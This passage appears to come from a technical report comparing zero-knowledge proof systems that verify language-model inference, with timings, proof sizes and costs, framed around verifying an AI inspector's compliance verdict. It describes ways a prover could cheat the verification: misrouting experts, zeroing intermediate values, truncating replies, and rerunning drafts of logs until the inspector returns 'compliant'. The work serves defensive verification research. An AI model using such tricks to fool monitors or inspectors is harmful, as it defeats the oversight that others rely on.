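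Even if every block and every token were checked, A could still choose any of the results within the tolerance. Sable's exact checks prevent this.

Song's prover is also slow for a partial check. It took 450 seconds on a data-centre GPU for a response from Qwen3-0.6B, using 153 samples and a setting that accepts a false claim with a probability of up to about one in a million. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove every step for 4,096 tokens of a model about 50 times larger, but it doesn't hide anything from the verifier.

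An exact proof of floating-point inference is possible in principle. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, a language model's computation on several types of Nvidia GPU. On an A100, for example, the circuits for matrix products take eight products at a time, line them up with the largest number in the group, cut off the digits that don't fit, and add the rest as integers. For exponentials, the program uses a 4 GB table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input. A proof system could express all of this because it is exact integer arithmetic.

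Proving the GPU's floating-point arithmetic exactly is difficult because it would take so many steps. The GPU cuts digits off each product before adding it, so sumcheck could not treat a matrix product as one sum, and the prover would need something like a lookup for every multiplication. For Qwen2.5-32B and a text of 16,384 tokens, that would be about 700 times as many lookups as Sable makes for the whole proof.

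## Dividing a large proof among layers, machines and nested proofs

Even with integer arithmetic, the trace of a long run is far larger than the model that produced it. For Qwen2.5-32B and a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's trace contains roughly 600 billion numbers, which take up about 2.4 TB at four bytes each. The model's 8-bit weights take up about 35 GB. The GPU that proved the run has 96 GB of memory, so the prover has to divide the work.

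### Why the prover needs the trace more than once

In a single large proof, the prover can't save memory by proving each layer as the model runs and then discarding the values. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the random questions come from a hash of the commitments, so the prover has to commit to the whole trace before it learns them. It then needs the same values again to compute the sumcheck polynomials. GKR also starts from the output, so the prover first needs the values that the model computed last. Sable avoids storing the whole trace by keeping only the values that pass between layers and recomputing the rest one layer at a time.

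Systems that keep the whole trace need a lot of memory even for much smaller models. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured zkGPT on a server with 192 processor cores. For GPT-2, the prover needed 240 GB of memory for 64 tokens and 532 GB for 256 tokens, although the model's weights fit in about a quarter of a gigabyte.

Extra cores hardly helped. The 64-token proof took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and still took 147.7 seconds with 192, because the threads spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. The model itself ran in 0.095 seconds, about 1,600 times faster. (Qu and colleagues reported 22 seconds for a GPT-2 proof, so their text was probably much shorter.)

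### One proof per layer

A layer's output depends only on the previous layer's output and its own weights, so the prover can prove each layer separately. But valid layer proofs alone don't prove the whole run. Suppose a model's first layer doubles its input and the second adds 1. For the input 3, the output should be 7. A dishonest prover could prove that the first layer turns 3 into 6 and that the second turns 9 into 10, and then report 10. Both proofs would be valid, even though the second layer's input should have been 6, not 9.

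Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, prevents this with commitments that neighbouring proofs share:

1. **Commit.** The prover runs the model and commits to the numbers at each boundary between layers. It multiplies each number by its own fixed point on an elliptic curve, adds up the results, and adds a random multiple of one further point as a mask. The commitment is a single point of about 64 bytes, however many numbers it covers.
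2. **Prove each layer.** The prover shows that it knows an input and an output that match the commitments on either side, that its weights match the model's commitment, and that the layer turns this input into this output.
3. **Check the joins.** The verifier checks every proof and makes sure that neighbouring proofs use the same commitment. It also hashes the commitments in order, which fixes their sequence. The verifier does this hashing itself, because hashing inside the proofs would add about 25,000 constraints per layer.

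The prover cannot feasibly use 6 in one proof and 9 in the next, because it would have to find two values with the same commitment. The error probabilities of the proofs add up, but for 12 layers Wang's bound is only about 10⁻³⁷. After the first step, no proof depends on another, so the prover can produce them in any order or in parallel.

Wang measured this only on very small layers. The width of a layer is the number of values it passes on for each token, which is 768 in GPT-2 and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B. On a processor with 64 GB of memory, Wang proved complete layers up to width 128, at 94 seconds each. At width 256, a complete layer no longer fit in memory, but Wang proved attention alone in 184 seconds. The MLP alone took about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768. Wang attributes this to the circuit's fixed size, which smaller models don't fill. The constant time is still surprising,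 because the MLP's matrix products grow 144-fold over that range.

All the figures for complete layers at GPT-2's width are extrapolations. Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, and about two minutes for all 12 layers on 12 GPUs. These projections look too optimistic. Wang assumes that attention time grows with the square of the width, which would raise it from 184 seconds to about 1,660 at width 768. Even if a GPU did all of that work 30 times faster, the top of Wang's assumed range, attention would take 55 seconds, but Wang projects 25. In Wang's own test, a consumer GPU performed the prover's main operation at most about twice as fast as a 32-thread processor, and was slower for small inputs.

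Sanjaya and colleagues provide better evidence, because they proved a complete model, GPT-2. They divided it into 12 parts, one per layer, and proved all of them at once on the same 192 cores. The proving time for 64 tokens fell from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds. The extra commitments added only 1 to 3 percent to the proving work. The proof grew from 109 to 269 KB, and verification still took about 0.3 seconds.

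The prover can also work through the parts one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. For 64 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 240 to 32 GB but nearly doubled the proving time, to 288.5 seconds. For 256 tokens, memory fell from 532 to 66 GB and the proof took 40 percent longer. Sanjaya and colleagues ran their tests only on CPUs, but 66 GB would fit in the memory of a single data-centre GPU.

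Dividing the proof makes it harder to keep the weights secret, because two proofs open the same boundary commitment and the prover needs enough masks to cover every opening. In models with connections that skip layers, a third proof may also open the commitment. The number of openings depends only on the architecture, so the prover knows in advance how much masking it needs.

The prover can divide the text too. Later tokens attend to the keys and values of earlier ones, so the prover has to commit to these and share them between parts. For 256 tokens, splitting the text into four as well as the model into 12 gave 48 parts and reduced proving time from 100.4 to 88.5 seconds. But the proof grew from 336 KB to 2.1 MB, and checking it took 2.9 seconds instead of 0.35. With 96 parts, proving time rose to 110.9 seconds.

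### Many machines

Once the parts are independent, they can run on separate machines. This shortens the wait for a proof, but the total computation stays the same or rises slightly.

DeepProve, from the company Lagrange, can also divide the work among several machines. Gailly and colleagues report that it then proves up to 1,855 tokens per minute, compared with 174 for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 when the work isn't divided. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The proof covers every token of the answer, whereas Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve starts from the finished text, so the proof doesn't have to reproduce the memory that a model uses while writing.

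These speeds are hard to interpret from the paper's abstract, which doesn't give the hardware, the number of machines or the model that reached 1,855. It also doesn't specify which size of Gemma 3 was used, and the sizes range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also matters whether the rate includes the prompt. At 86 tokens per minute, proving a 97-token verdict on 4,000 tokens of logs would take just over a minute if only the verdict counts, but about 48 minutes if the logs count too.

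Lagrange describes a network of specialized provers that divide a single inference among them. This could suit a company that wants cheap proofs about public data. A would need to use its own machines, because each machine has to hold the part of the trace that it proves, and an outside operator could learn something about A's logs from that part.

Several machines can also cooperate on a single sumcheck. In every round, the prover adds up values over a whole table, so each machine can add up its own share and send a few numbers to a coordinator, which combines them and returns the next random number. This requires no extra commitments, but the machines have to wait for one another after every round. Proving one layer in Sable takes several thousand rounds, and Solberg found it worthwhile to cut the hashing step between rounds from 26 to 9 microseconds. A message between machines can easily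 take longer than that, so independent proofs with shared commitments are probably the better choice for a model with many layers.

### Proofs that check other proofs

Dividing a proof leaves B with many proofs to check. The prover can combine them into one by nesting them. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can make a new proof that it holds two proofs that pass this check. B then checks only the new proof. Merging in pairs reduces 64 proofs to 32, then to 16, and after six rounds to one. The merged proofs don't grow, because each covers the same task of checking two others.

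To nest one proof inside another, the prover has to express the verifier's work on the inner proof as equations. With elliptic curves, the verifier's arithmetic is in a different field from the one the proof uses, and imitating one field inside another takes many equations. Designers therefore often alternate between two curves, chosen so that each can directly handle the other's arithmetic.

ZK-DeepSeek, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses nested proofs for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The prover cuts each table into short segments and proves each segment separately. It then merges these proofs into proofs of rows, components and layers, and finally into one proof of the whole run. At every level the paper measures, a proof is 32 to 36 KB and takes about a third of a second to check.

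The ZK-DeepSeek paper reports times only for single components, measured on a desktop workstation with 24 tokens of text. One matrix product with 3.7 million weights took 57 hours, and the softmax step of one layer took 11 hours. About 95 percent of the 57 hours went into proofs about the weights, which the paper proposes to reuse in later runs. At that rate, preparing such proofs for all 671 billion weights would take the workstation more than a thousand years. According to the paper, GPUs should speed this up by several orders of magnitude. So far, it offers a design for proving a very large model but does not show that anyone has carried it out.

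Reusing the weight proofs also appears unsafe. To join two components, the prover treats the table between them as a polynomial and shows that both components give the same value for it at a random number z. This works only if the prover fixes the table before learning z. The weight proofs already depend on z, so a prover who reused them would know z in advance. In arithmetic modulo 13, for example, a prover who knew that z = 4 could replace the list (3, 2) with (7, 1), because 3 + 4 × 2 and 7 + 4 × 1 both equal 11.

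Accumulation is a less demanding way to merge proofs. The prover combines many claims into one, and the verifier does the expensive check only once, at the end. Take the claims 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 7, which are both true modulo 13. The prover first sends the cross term 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22, or 9. The verifier then picks a random number, here 3, and the two claims combine as follows:

- First factor: 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, or 1
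- Second factor: 3 + 3 × 5 = 18, or 5
- Result: 6 + 3 × 9 + 3² × 7 = 96, or 5

Since 1 × 5 = 5, the combined claim is true. If either original claim had been false, the combined claim would have been true for at most two of the 13 possible random numbers.

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses accumulation for neural networks. Its compiler divides a model into basic blocks, such as matrix products and table lookups, and proves each with a protocol suited to it. Mira, the accumulation scheme it builds on, adds proofs to a running total one at a time. ZKTorch changes this so that any two totals can be combined. A thousand proofs then need ten rounds of merging, which many cores can share, instead of about a thousand consecutive steps. This made proving up to six times faster. ZKTorch handles 61 kinds of layer, and Chen and colleagues report complete proofs on a single server for every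 model in the edge-computing part of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Because ZKTorch uses KZG commitments, A and B would first have to hold a setup ceremony.

Nesting would help Sable greatly because its proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is about 141 MB and takes 19 seconds to check. To prepare for nesting, Solberg reduced the verifier's work from 17.8 million to 4.2 million hash steps. At 2.8 microseconds per step, proving the equations for these steps would take about 12 seconds, compared with 92.5 seconds for the main proof. The hash circuit is only the first component of the nested proof, and Solberg has not finished the rest.

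A zero-knowledge outer proof would also protect closed weights, because B would receive only that proof, and the inner proofs that gradually reveal the weights would stay with the prover.

### Which models the divided systems have proved

zkPyTorch, a 2025 compiler by Xie, Lu and colleagues, turns ordinary model code into proofs. zkPyTorch reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on one processor core. This time can't be compared directly with times on GPUs or on servers with many cores. If that rate held for a text of 4,096 tokens, one core would need about a week.

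*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds a proof of inference from reusable operators, each with its own protocol. The abstract of the August preprint reports smaller proofs and faster verification than in earlier systems but gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how large a model the method can handle.

| System | Date | Largest model proved | Hardware | Time | Proof size | Weights hidden |
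|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | 2025 | Llama-3 8B | one core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| ZKTorch | July 2025 | all MLPerf Edge v4.1 models | one server | up to 6× faster with parallel merging | at least 3× smaller than zkCNN's | yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek | Nov. 2025 | single components of DeepSeek-V3 | workstation | 57 hours for one matrix product | 32–36 KB | yes |
| DeepProve | June 2026 | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (size not given) | – | 174 and 86 tokens per minute; up to 1,855 distributed | – | described as zero-knowledge |
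| zkComposer | July 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 192 cores | 30.6 s for 64 tokens | 269 KB | yes |
| NanoZK | 2026 | one layer of width 128 | one processor, 64 GB | 94 s | 5.7 KB | yes |

NanoZK, zkComposer, ZK-DeepSeek and ZKTorch all rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break. For evidence meant to last decades, A and B would need to join the parts with hash-based commitments instead. Solberg plans to do this in Sable's outer proof, which would use the same hash function as the main proof. Reusing it would make the nested circuit larger than a hash function designed for proofs would, but A and B wouldn't have to trust a second hash function.

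## Proofs of models with 30 billion to 400 billion parameters

zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024, and older accounts often give that size as the limit of the method. By late 2026, VerInf and FlashProve had both proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, the mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, and Sable had proved runs of three Qwen models with 30 to 33 billion. Per active parameter and token, the slowest of these proofs took several thousand times as long as the fastest. Some of that gap comes from the hardware, and the proofs also differ in how much they cover.

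### VerInf

The open-source system VerInf proved a run of Maverick before FlashProve did. 孙 reports that VerInf took about 14.3 hours to prove a forward pass over 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer that Nvidia sells to AI developers. The proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took about 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

Checking therefore took longer than proving, and far longer than rerunning the model would have. Each token uses about 16 billion of Maverick's weights, so 1,000 tokens need about 16 trillion multiplications. Even at only 100 billion per second, a processor would finish in under three minutes. B would do better to rerun the inspector unless its weights were secret. In that case, B might accept a day's wait for each verdict, but about 21 proofs would fill a two-terabyte drive.

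VerInf proved a very large model on a DGX Spark, which has only 128 GB of memory. By comparison, the 4-bit version of Maverick that FlashProve uses takes up about 232 GB.

### FlashProve's speed

FlashProve came out in early November 2026. Anthropic developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT, and two companies that build proof systems, StarkWare and Succinct. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the optimization. The prover needs one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, 24 CPU cores, and about 290 GB of RAM. It accepts requests of up to 1,024 tokens, including both prompt and reply, and can prove up to 64 requests in a batch.

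Razzaq gives the proving rate for three batch sizes, from which the times below follow.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111 | about 223 s | 9.3 s |
| 64 | 123 | about 531 s | 8.3 s |

According to FlashProve's documentation, batches of 64 are unreliable on an 80 GB card, so the usual throughput figure is 110 tokens per second for batches of 24.

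Each request has a separate 18.8 MB proof. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one, so the verifier could use an ordinary laptop. Checking takes longer than running the model, which takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time per request in Anthropic's tests, but the verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's, and B can check it about 3,700 times as fast. FlashProve also proves a single request about 900 times as fast. Better hardware probably accounts for a factor of about ten of that speedup, since an H100 reads its memory roughly 12 times as fast as a DGX Spark. The rest presumably comes from the proof system.

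### Proving only the experts that ran

FlashProve's trace contains only the experts that ran, so its size depends on Maverick's 16 to 17 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion.

The prover also has to show that each token went to the right expert. A small matrix product, called the router, gives every expert a score, and the token goes to the expert with the highest score. If the proof didn't cover this step, A could send any token to any of a layer's 128 experts and try different routes until the verdict changed, all while using the genuine weights.

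The same problem arises in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where each token goes to eight experts. Solberg specifies the choice exactly. The router's scores are whole numbers in units of 1/256, so two experts can tie, and the lower-numbered expert then wins. The scores also determine how much each chosen expert contributes. In a simplified case with only two experts whose scores differ by 1, their exponentials in Sable's table would be 4,096 and 1,507. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 11,977 and 4,407 in units of 1/16,384. A cannot change the experts or their shares.

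According to Razzaq, the prover's work grows with the active parameters, but his figures suggest that this holds only for large batches. His timings fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. For 64 requests, this predicts 509 seconds, close to the measured 531. For a single request, the fixed time is therefore almost nine-tenths of the total.

Much of the fixed time is probably spent on the weights. If the router spread tokens evenly, a request of 1,024 tokens would send about eight to each expert and leave almost no expert unused. In sumcheck, the prover folds each table of weights once, however many tokens use it, so it would have to fold nearly the whole model even for a single request. A batch of 24 requests would spread the same folding over about 192 tokens per expert. The commitment also covers all 400 billion weights, and 孙 reports that a whole batch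 shares the values opened from it. A single request may also be too small to keep the GPU busy, which would add to the fixed time.

The headline rate may not apply to A and B, because an inspector that gives one verdict a month has no other customers whose requests could fill the batch. If its whole task fits into one request, the rate is 17 tokens per second, and it reaches 110 only if A divides the logs into about 24 separate requests.

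### Streaming the weights and proving after the reply

The GPU can't hold 232 GB of weights, so the prover keeps them in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU in pieces. It divides the layers and the trace in the same way. At 50 GB per second, a typical rate for an H100's connection to the rest of the computer, copying all the weights once takes about 5 seconds. Even copying them several times would take much less than the 223 seconds for a batch of 24. The server in Anthropic's comparison runs the model on eight H100s, so a company could prove a model on a much smaller machine than the one that serves it.

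Because the proof comes after the reply, the prover can batch requests. But 孙 points out that a customer may act on a tampered reply before the proof arrives, and that nobody can take back information leaked through a reply. A and B can avoid the first problem by agreeing that a verdict has no effect until B has checked its proof, and a few minutes' delay would hardly matter to them.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is harder to work around. A's 4,000 tokens of logs would fill about four requests, or more once each includes the instructions. The inspector could judge each part separately, but it would miss contradictions between parts. A and B could have the inspector summarize each part and then judge the summaries together, with a proof for every step, but the summaries might leave out the detail that reveals a breach.

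### What a FlashProve proof checks

The rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt, but by default each proof checks only one output token. It shows that this token is the model's highest-scoring choice given all the tokens before it. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or one every 9.3 seconds. A would need 97 proofs to have every token of a 97-token verdict checked this way, with each proof covering one more token than the last. These proofs would fill just over four batches and take about 15 minutes.

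FlashProve's optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, using a looser rule than requiring each token to have the highest score. 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time, which makes sense because the proof has to cover the model's pass over the whole text anyway. Counting only the checked reply tokens, the rate was about 39.1 per second, so the reply presumably made up a little over a third of each text.

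FlashProve does not check random sampling, but that matters little for an inspector that always picks its highest-scoring token. FlashProve also has no rule for where a reply must end, which is a bigger concern because, as Solberg notes, a shortened reply passes as a complete one. B could protect itself by rejecting any verdict that doesn't end with the model's end-of-text token, as long as the proof also covers that token.

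### Sable's speed

Solberg measured Sable on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation GPU. For Qwen2.5-32B, the proof took 92.5 seconds for one 4,096-token text, 253 seconds for four such texts, and 398 seconds for one 16,384-token text. The prover used at most 188 GB of system RAM.

Proving four texts in one batch takes only 2.7 times as long as proving one, so batching saves time here too. The times fit a fixed 39 seconds per proof plus about 54 seconds per text, but two measurements can't confirm that pattern.

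The four short texts and the long one contain the same number of tokens, so the extra 145 seconds for the long text must come mainly from attention, which compares about four times as many pairs of positions there. If proving time for attention grows in proportion, attention takes about 48 of the 253 seconds for the short texts and 193 of the 398 seconds for the long one. This agrees with Solberg's statement that attention makes up about half the work at 16,384 tokens.

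Part of Sable's speed comes from keeping the GPU busy. The GPU computes the Fiat–Shamir hashes itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the main processor after every round of sumcheck. Because the layers of Qwen2.5-32B all have the same shape, the prover records the GPU's commands for one middle layer and replays them for the others.

Qwen3-32B has about as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof for 4,096 tokens took 121.8 seconds, about a third longer. It has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40 and also normalizes each head's queries and keys, which adds more non-linear steps. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 84.7 seconds, only slightly less than Qwen2.5-32B, even though it uses about a tenth as many weights per token.

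Sable's proofs for the three models are 111 to 500 MB, and checking them takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are 6 to 27 times smaller, but each covers a shorter text. The proof size per token is about 18 KB for FlashProve, 34 KB for Sable (with 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B), and about 94 MB for VerInf.

Sable makes one proof for all the texts in a batch. The verifier needs every text and also sees some intermediate values from each. That would be fine if all four texts were logs that B may read, but a company couldn't batch requests from different customers this way. With FlashProve it could, because each request gets its own zero-knowledge proof.

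A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the stopping rule. Sable is therefore a better fit than FlashProve if the inspector's weights are public and B may read the logs, and it can already handle texts of 4,000 tokens. FlashProve suits closed weights, but so far only for short texts.

### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next is by Song, an independent researcher, and not by Anthropic, despite its name. It proves random samples of a floating-point run and aims to hide more than FlashProve does, including the number of layers, their width and the number format.

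A simple random sample of the computation would make it easy to cheat on the reply. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, a company could write the whole reply with a cheaper model and about 95 percent of the computation would still be correct. Song therefore takes separate samples of the prompt's computation, the reply's computation and the reply's tokens.

Proofs that anyone can check use 105 samples from each of these three groups by default. If half of a group is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a cheat who privately tries 2⁶⁴ variations of the proof has at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success for that group. In another mode, the random seed for the samples comes from outside, which limits the cheat to about 2³⁰ attempts, so 51 samples per group are enough to reduce the chance to about 2⁻²¹. Song's 450-second test on Qwen3-0.6B used this second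 mode and produced an 8 MiB proof. The system also rejected all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tried.

Song labels each technical claim by its evidence, such as a mathematical proof, a measurement or an assumption, and marks some questions as open. One is whether the newest prover, which produced the 450-second result, is zero-knowledge. The usual way to prove this is to construct a simulator, a program that can produce convincing proofs without knowing the secrets. If such a program exists, the proofs can't reveal the secrets. Song has not yet completed this argument for the new prover. The architecture isn't fully hidden yet either, since the settings for dense models still reveal their rough dimensions.

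The tests on larger models were more limited. Song ran the 36-layer Qwen3-4B only in a reduced development setting. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the prover took 1.49 seconds to produce one kind of partial proof, in which the weights involved were public. These tests suggest that the method works with larger models, but they don't show how long a complete, private proof would take.

Song also excludes some cheats from the guarantee, including one that would worry B. In a model with 80 layers, a dishonest prover could set the prompt's intermediate values to zero after layer 6. This would skip about 92 percent of the computation for the prompt, yet Song estimates that only about 4 percent of the computation would count as wrong, far below the default limit of 50 percent. Song considers the trick too exotic for companies that want to save money, and nobody has measured how it affects the output. But A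 might use the trick to try to make the inspector read A's logs less carefully.

### Comparing the overheads

Published overheads, relative to running the model, are 41 to 50 times for Sable and 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, but these figures are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used inference program, running an FP8 version of Maverick on eight H100s. Solberg compared Sable with Solberg's own engine for the integer model. When serving 32 requests at once, that engine takes 2.7 times as long to process prompts as an FP8 version. If the same factor applied to the runs that Solberg proved, Sable's overhead against an FP8 engine would be about 110 to 135 times.

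FlashProve's overhead also depends on the baseline. In batches of 24, the prover uses about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM does for the same requests. At its highest tested load, vLLM uses its GPUs more efficiently, so the ratio rises to about 94 even though proving is no slower. Further improvements to ordinary inference would raise the overhead in the same way.

Anthropic's baseline includes only the time to process the text in a single pass. Generating a reply token by token takes more GPU time per token, so for requests with long replies, proving would add less than 72 to 94 times the total GPU time needed to serve them. The overhead would be closer to the published figures for an inspector that reads many pages of logs and writes a short verdict.

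### Time per active parameter and token

A comparison that doesn't depend on an inference engine is the proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of active parameters. Solberg counts 16.15 billion active parameters for Maverick, slightly fewer than the usual 17 billion. A FlashProve batch of 24 requests has 24,576 tokens, so the result is

223 s / (24,576 × 16.15 billion) ≈ 0.56 picoseconds

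For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.76 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM took about 30 picoseconds on an older GPU, and VerInf took about 3,200.

FlashProve has an advantage in this comparison because its shorter texts require less work for attention. If Sable proved sixteen texts of 1,024 tokens instead of four of 4,096, its attention time should fall from 48 seconds to about 12, and its total time from 253 seconds to about 217, or 0.41 picoseconds. Sable would then be somewhat faster than FlashProve on texts of the same length, but FlashProve also hides the weights and the intermediate values.

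The measure also favours models with wide layers. A table with 5,120 rows and 27,648 columns, as in Qwen2.5-32B, contains about 142 million weights. For each token, it has 5,120 inputs and 27,648 outputs, and most of the proving work comes from such inputs and outputs. The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B have much smaller tables, 2,048 by 768, with nearly eight times as many inputs and outputs per weight. This probably explains most of why Sable takes 6.3 picoseconds for that model, about nine times as long as for Qwen2.5-32B. Maverick's experts are much wider, so FlashProve's lead over Sable on mixture-of-experts models, which Solberg puts at 6 to 11 times, may be due as much to the model as to the prover.

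The GPUs differ as well. An H100 reads its memory nearly twice as fast as an RTX PRO 6000, but the RTX PRO 6000 can do more 32-bit integer operations per second, which suits Sable's 31-bit field. Nobody has yet run both provers on the same model and GPU, so a difference of less than about a factor of two between FlashProve and Sable probably isn't meaningful.

The proofs also differ in their target security levels. FlashProve's tests used a target of 128 bits, which means a cheating prover would have a chance of about 2⁻¹²⁸ of succeeding on each attempt. Sable's bound is 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, which would rise to about 2⁻³⁹ after 2⁶⁴ attempts. That is close to Song's bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ for the public mode, but Song's bound covers only cheating above the chosen limit, while Sable's covers even a single wrong token.

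In the table, a dash means no figure is available. FlashProve-Next has no figure for time per parameter and token because it proves only samples.

| System | Model and text | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights | Checks random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 30 | under 0.2 MB | 1–3 s | yes | – |
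| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,000 tokens | DGX Spark | 14.3 hours | 3,200 | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours | – | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | H100 | 59 s | 3.6 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | yes | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 × 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s per request | yes | no |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.71 | 141 MB | 19 s | no | yes |
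| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4 × 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 0.48 | – | – | no | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 0.76 | – | – | no | yes |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 121.8 s | 0.93 | – | – | no | yes |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.3 | – | – | no | yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | RTX 6000D | 450 s | – | 8.4 MB | – | intended, not yet proved | yes, within a limit |

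## What it would cost to prove one inspector's verdict

The proofs measured so far cover texts of up to 16,384 tokens and models of up to 400 billion parameters. An inspector chosen in late 2026 could well be a larger model reading longer texts, so the cost of proving its verdict must be extrapolated from these measurements.

### How large the inspector would have to be

One of the strongest models with public weights is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in October 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that it has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the architecture described in Kimi K3's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, should apply to both. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts with 93 layers. Each token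 uses 16 of 896 experts per layer and 104 billion parameters in total. The model can read 1,048,576 tokens at once, 64 times the length of the longest text in Solberg's proofs.

Other open models are smaller. *MoonshotAI*, a page on the listing site Best AI Roundup, lists the older Kimi K2 at one trillion parameters, with 32 billion used per token, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 550 billion, with 55 billion used per token. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't estimate the cost of a proof for one of them.

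If A and B agree on a fixed log format and ask only whether any training run used more than a certain number of chips, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters may be good enough, and an ordinary program could do most of the counting. It takes much more judgement to tell whether jobs labelled as weather simulations are really training a language model.

A will also have time to prepare its evidence. If the inspector's weights are public, A can privately run the inspector on different drafts of its logs until it returns "compliant", and can use a stronger model to write the drafts. A proof of inference doesn't prevent this, because the inspector really did return that verdict. A larger inspector should be harder to mislead, though A can search for its weak points in the same way. B would therefore want the strongest inspector the two sides can afford to prove, and would want its own best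 models to try to fool each candidate during testing.

### Length and the number of passes

An inspector may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before its conclusion. The prover still needs only one pass over the finished text to check all of it, because later tokens don't change the scores at earlier positions.

The work needed for a proof depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model wrote. Solberg timed texts of random tokens followed by 16 generated ones. Replacing the random tokens with Wikipedia text changed the time for 4,096 tokens from 92.5 to 92.3 seconds, and having the model sample its tokens at random had the same effect. Checking that a token had the highest score takes about 152,000 lookups. For 30,000 tokens of reasoning, that is 4.6 billion lookups, or about 0.02 percent of those in a proof for 131,072 tokens.

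### A formula for the proving time

For a single text of S tokens, the proving time should be roughly

T = c + aS + bS²

The constant c covers work that doesn't depend on the text, such as opening the weight commitment. The term aS covers the steps the prover repeats for each token, including rounding, normalization and activation functions. The term bS² covers attention, which compares pairs of positions.

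All three numbers can be calculated from Solberg's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison with four texts of 4,096 tokens showed that attention accounts for about 193 of the 397.5 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, which leaves about 205 seconds for the other two terms.

A single text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds. It has a sixteenth of the long text's pairs, which account for 12 seconds, and the remaining 80.5 seconds are the fixed time plus a quarter of the long text's linear time. The gap between 205 and 80.5 is three quarters of that linear time. The linear time is therefore 166 seconds, and the fixed time is 39. If n is the length of the text divided by 16,384, then

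T = 39 + 166n + 193n² seconds

Suppose A's logs, the instructions, the reasoning and the verdict add up to 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words. Then n is 8, and the proof takes

39 + 1,328 + 12,352 = 13,719 seconds

Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the GPU. At that price, a proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. A proof for 131,072 tokens would take about 3.8 hours on one GPU and cost about $9.50, with attention accounting for 90 percent of the cost. For 1,048,576 tokens, the longest text that Sable's number formats allow, the formula gives about nine days and $560.

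The estimate for 131,072 tokens extrapolates to eight times the longest length measured. The formula has three unknowns and was fitted to three timings, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it is right.

Solberg's timings for Qwen3-30B-A3B allow a better test. They were 84.7, 181.9 and 265.7 seconds for the same three workloads, which gives T = 52 + 102n + 112n². This model has 48 layers of 32 attention heads, compared with 64 layers of 40 in Qwen2.5-32B. Dividing the attention time by the number of pairs in all heads gives 0.54 nanoseconds per pair for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-32B. The close agreement between two quite different models suggests that the largest term in the estimate is about right, at least near the measured lengths.

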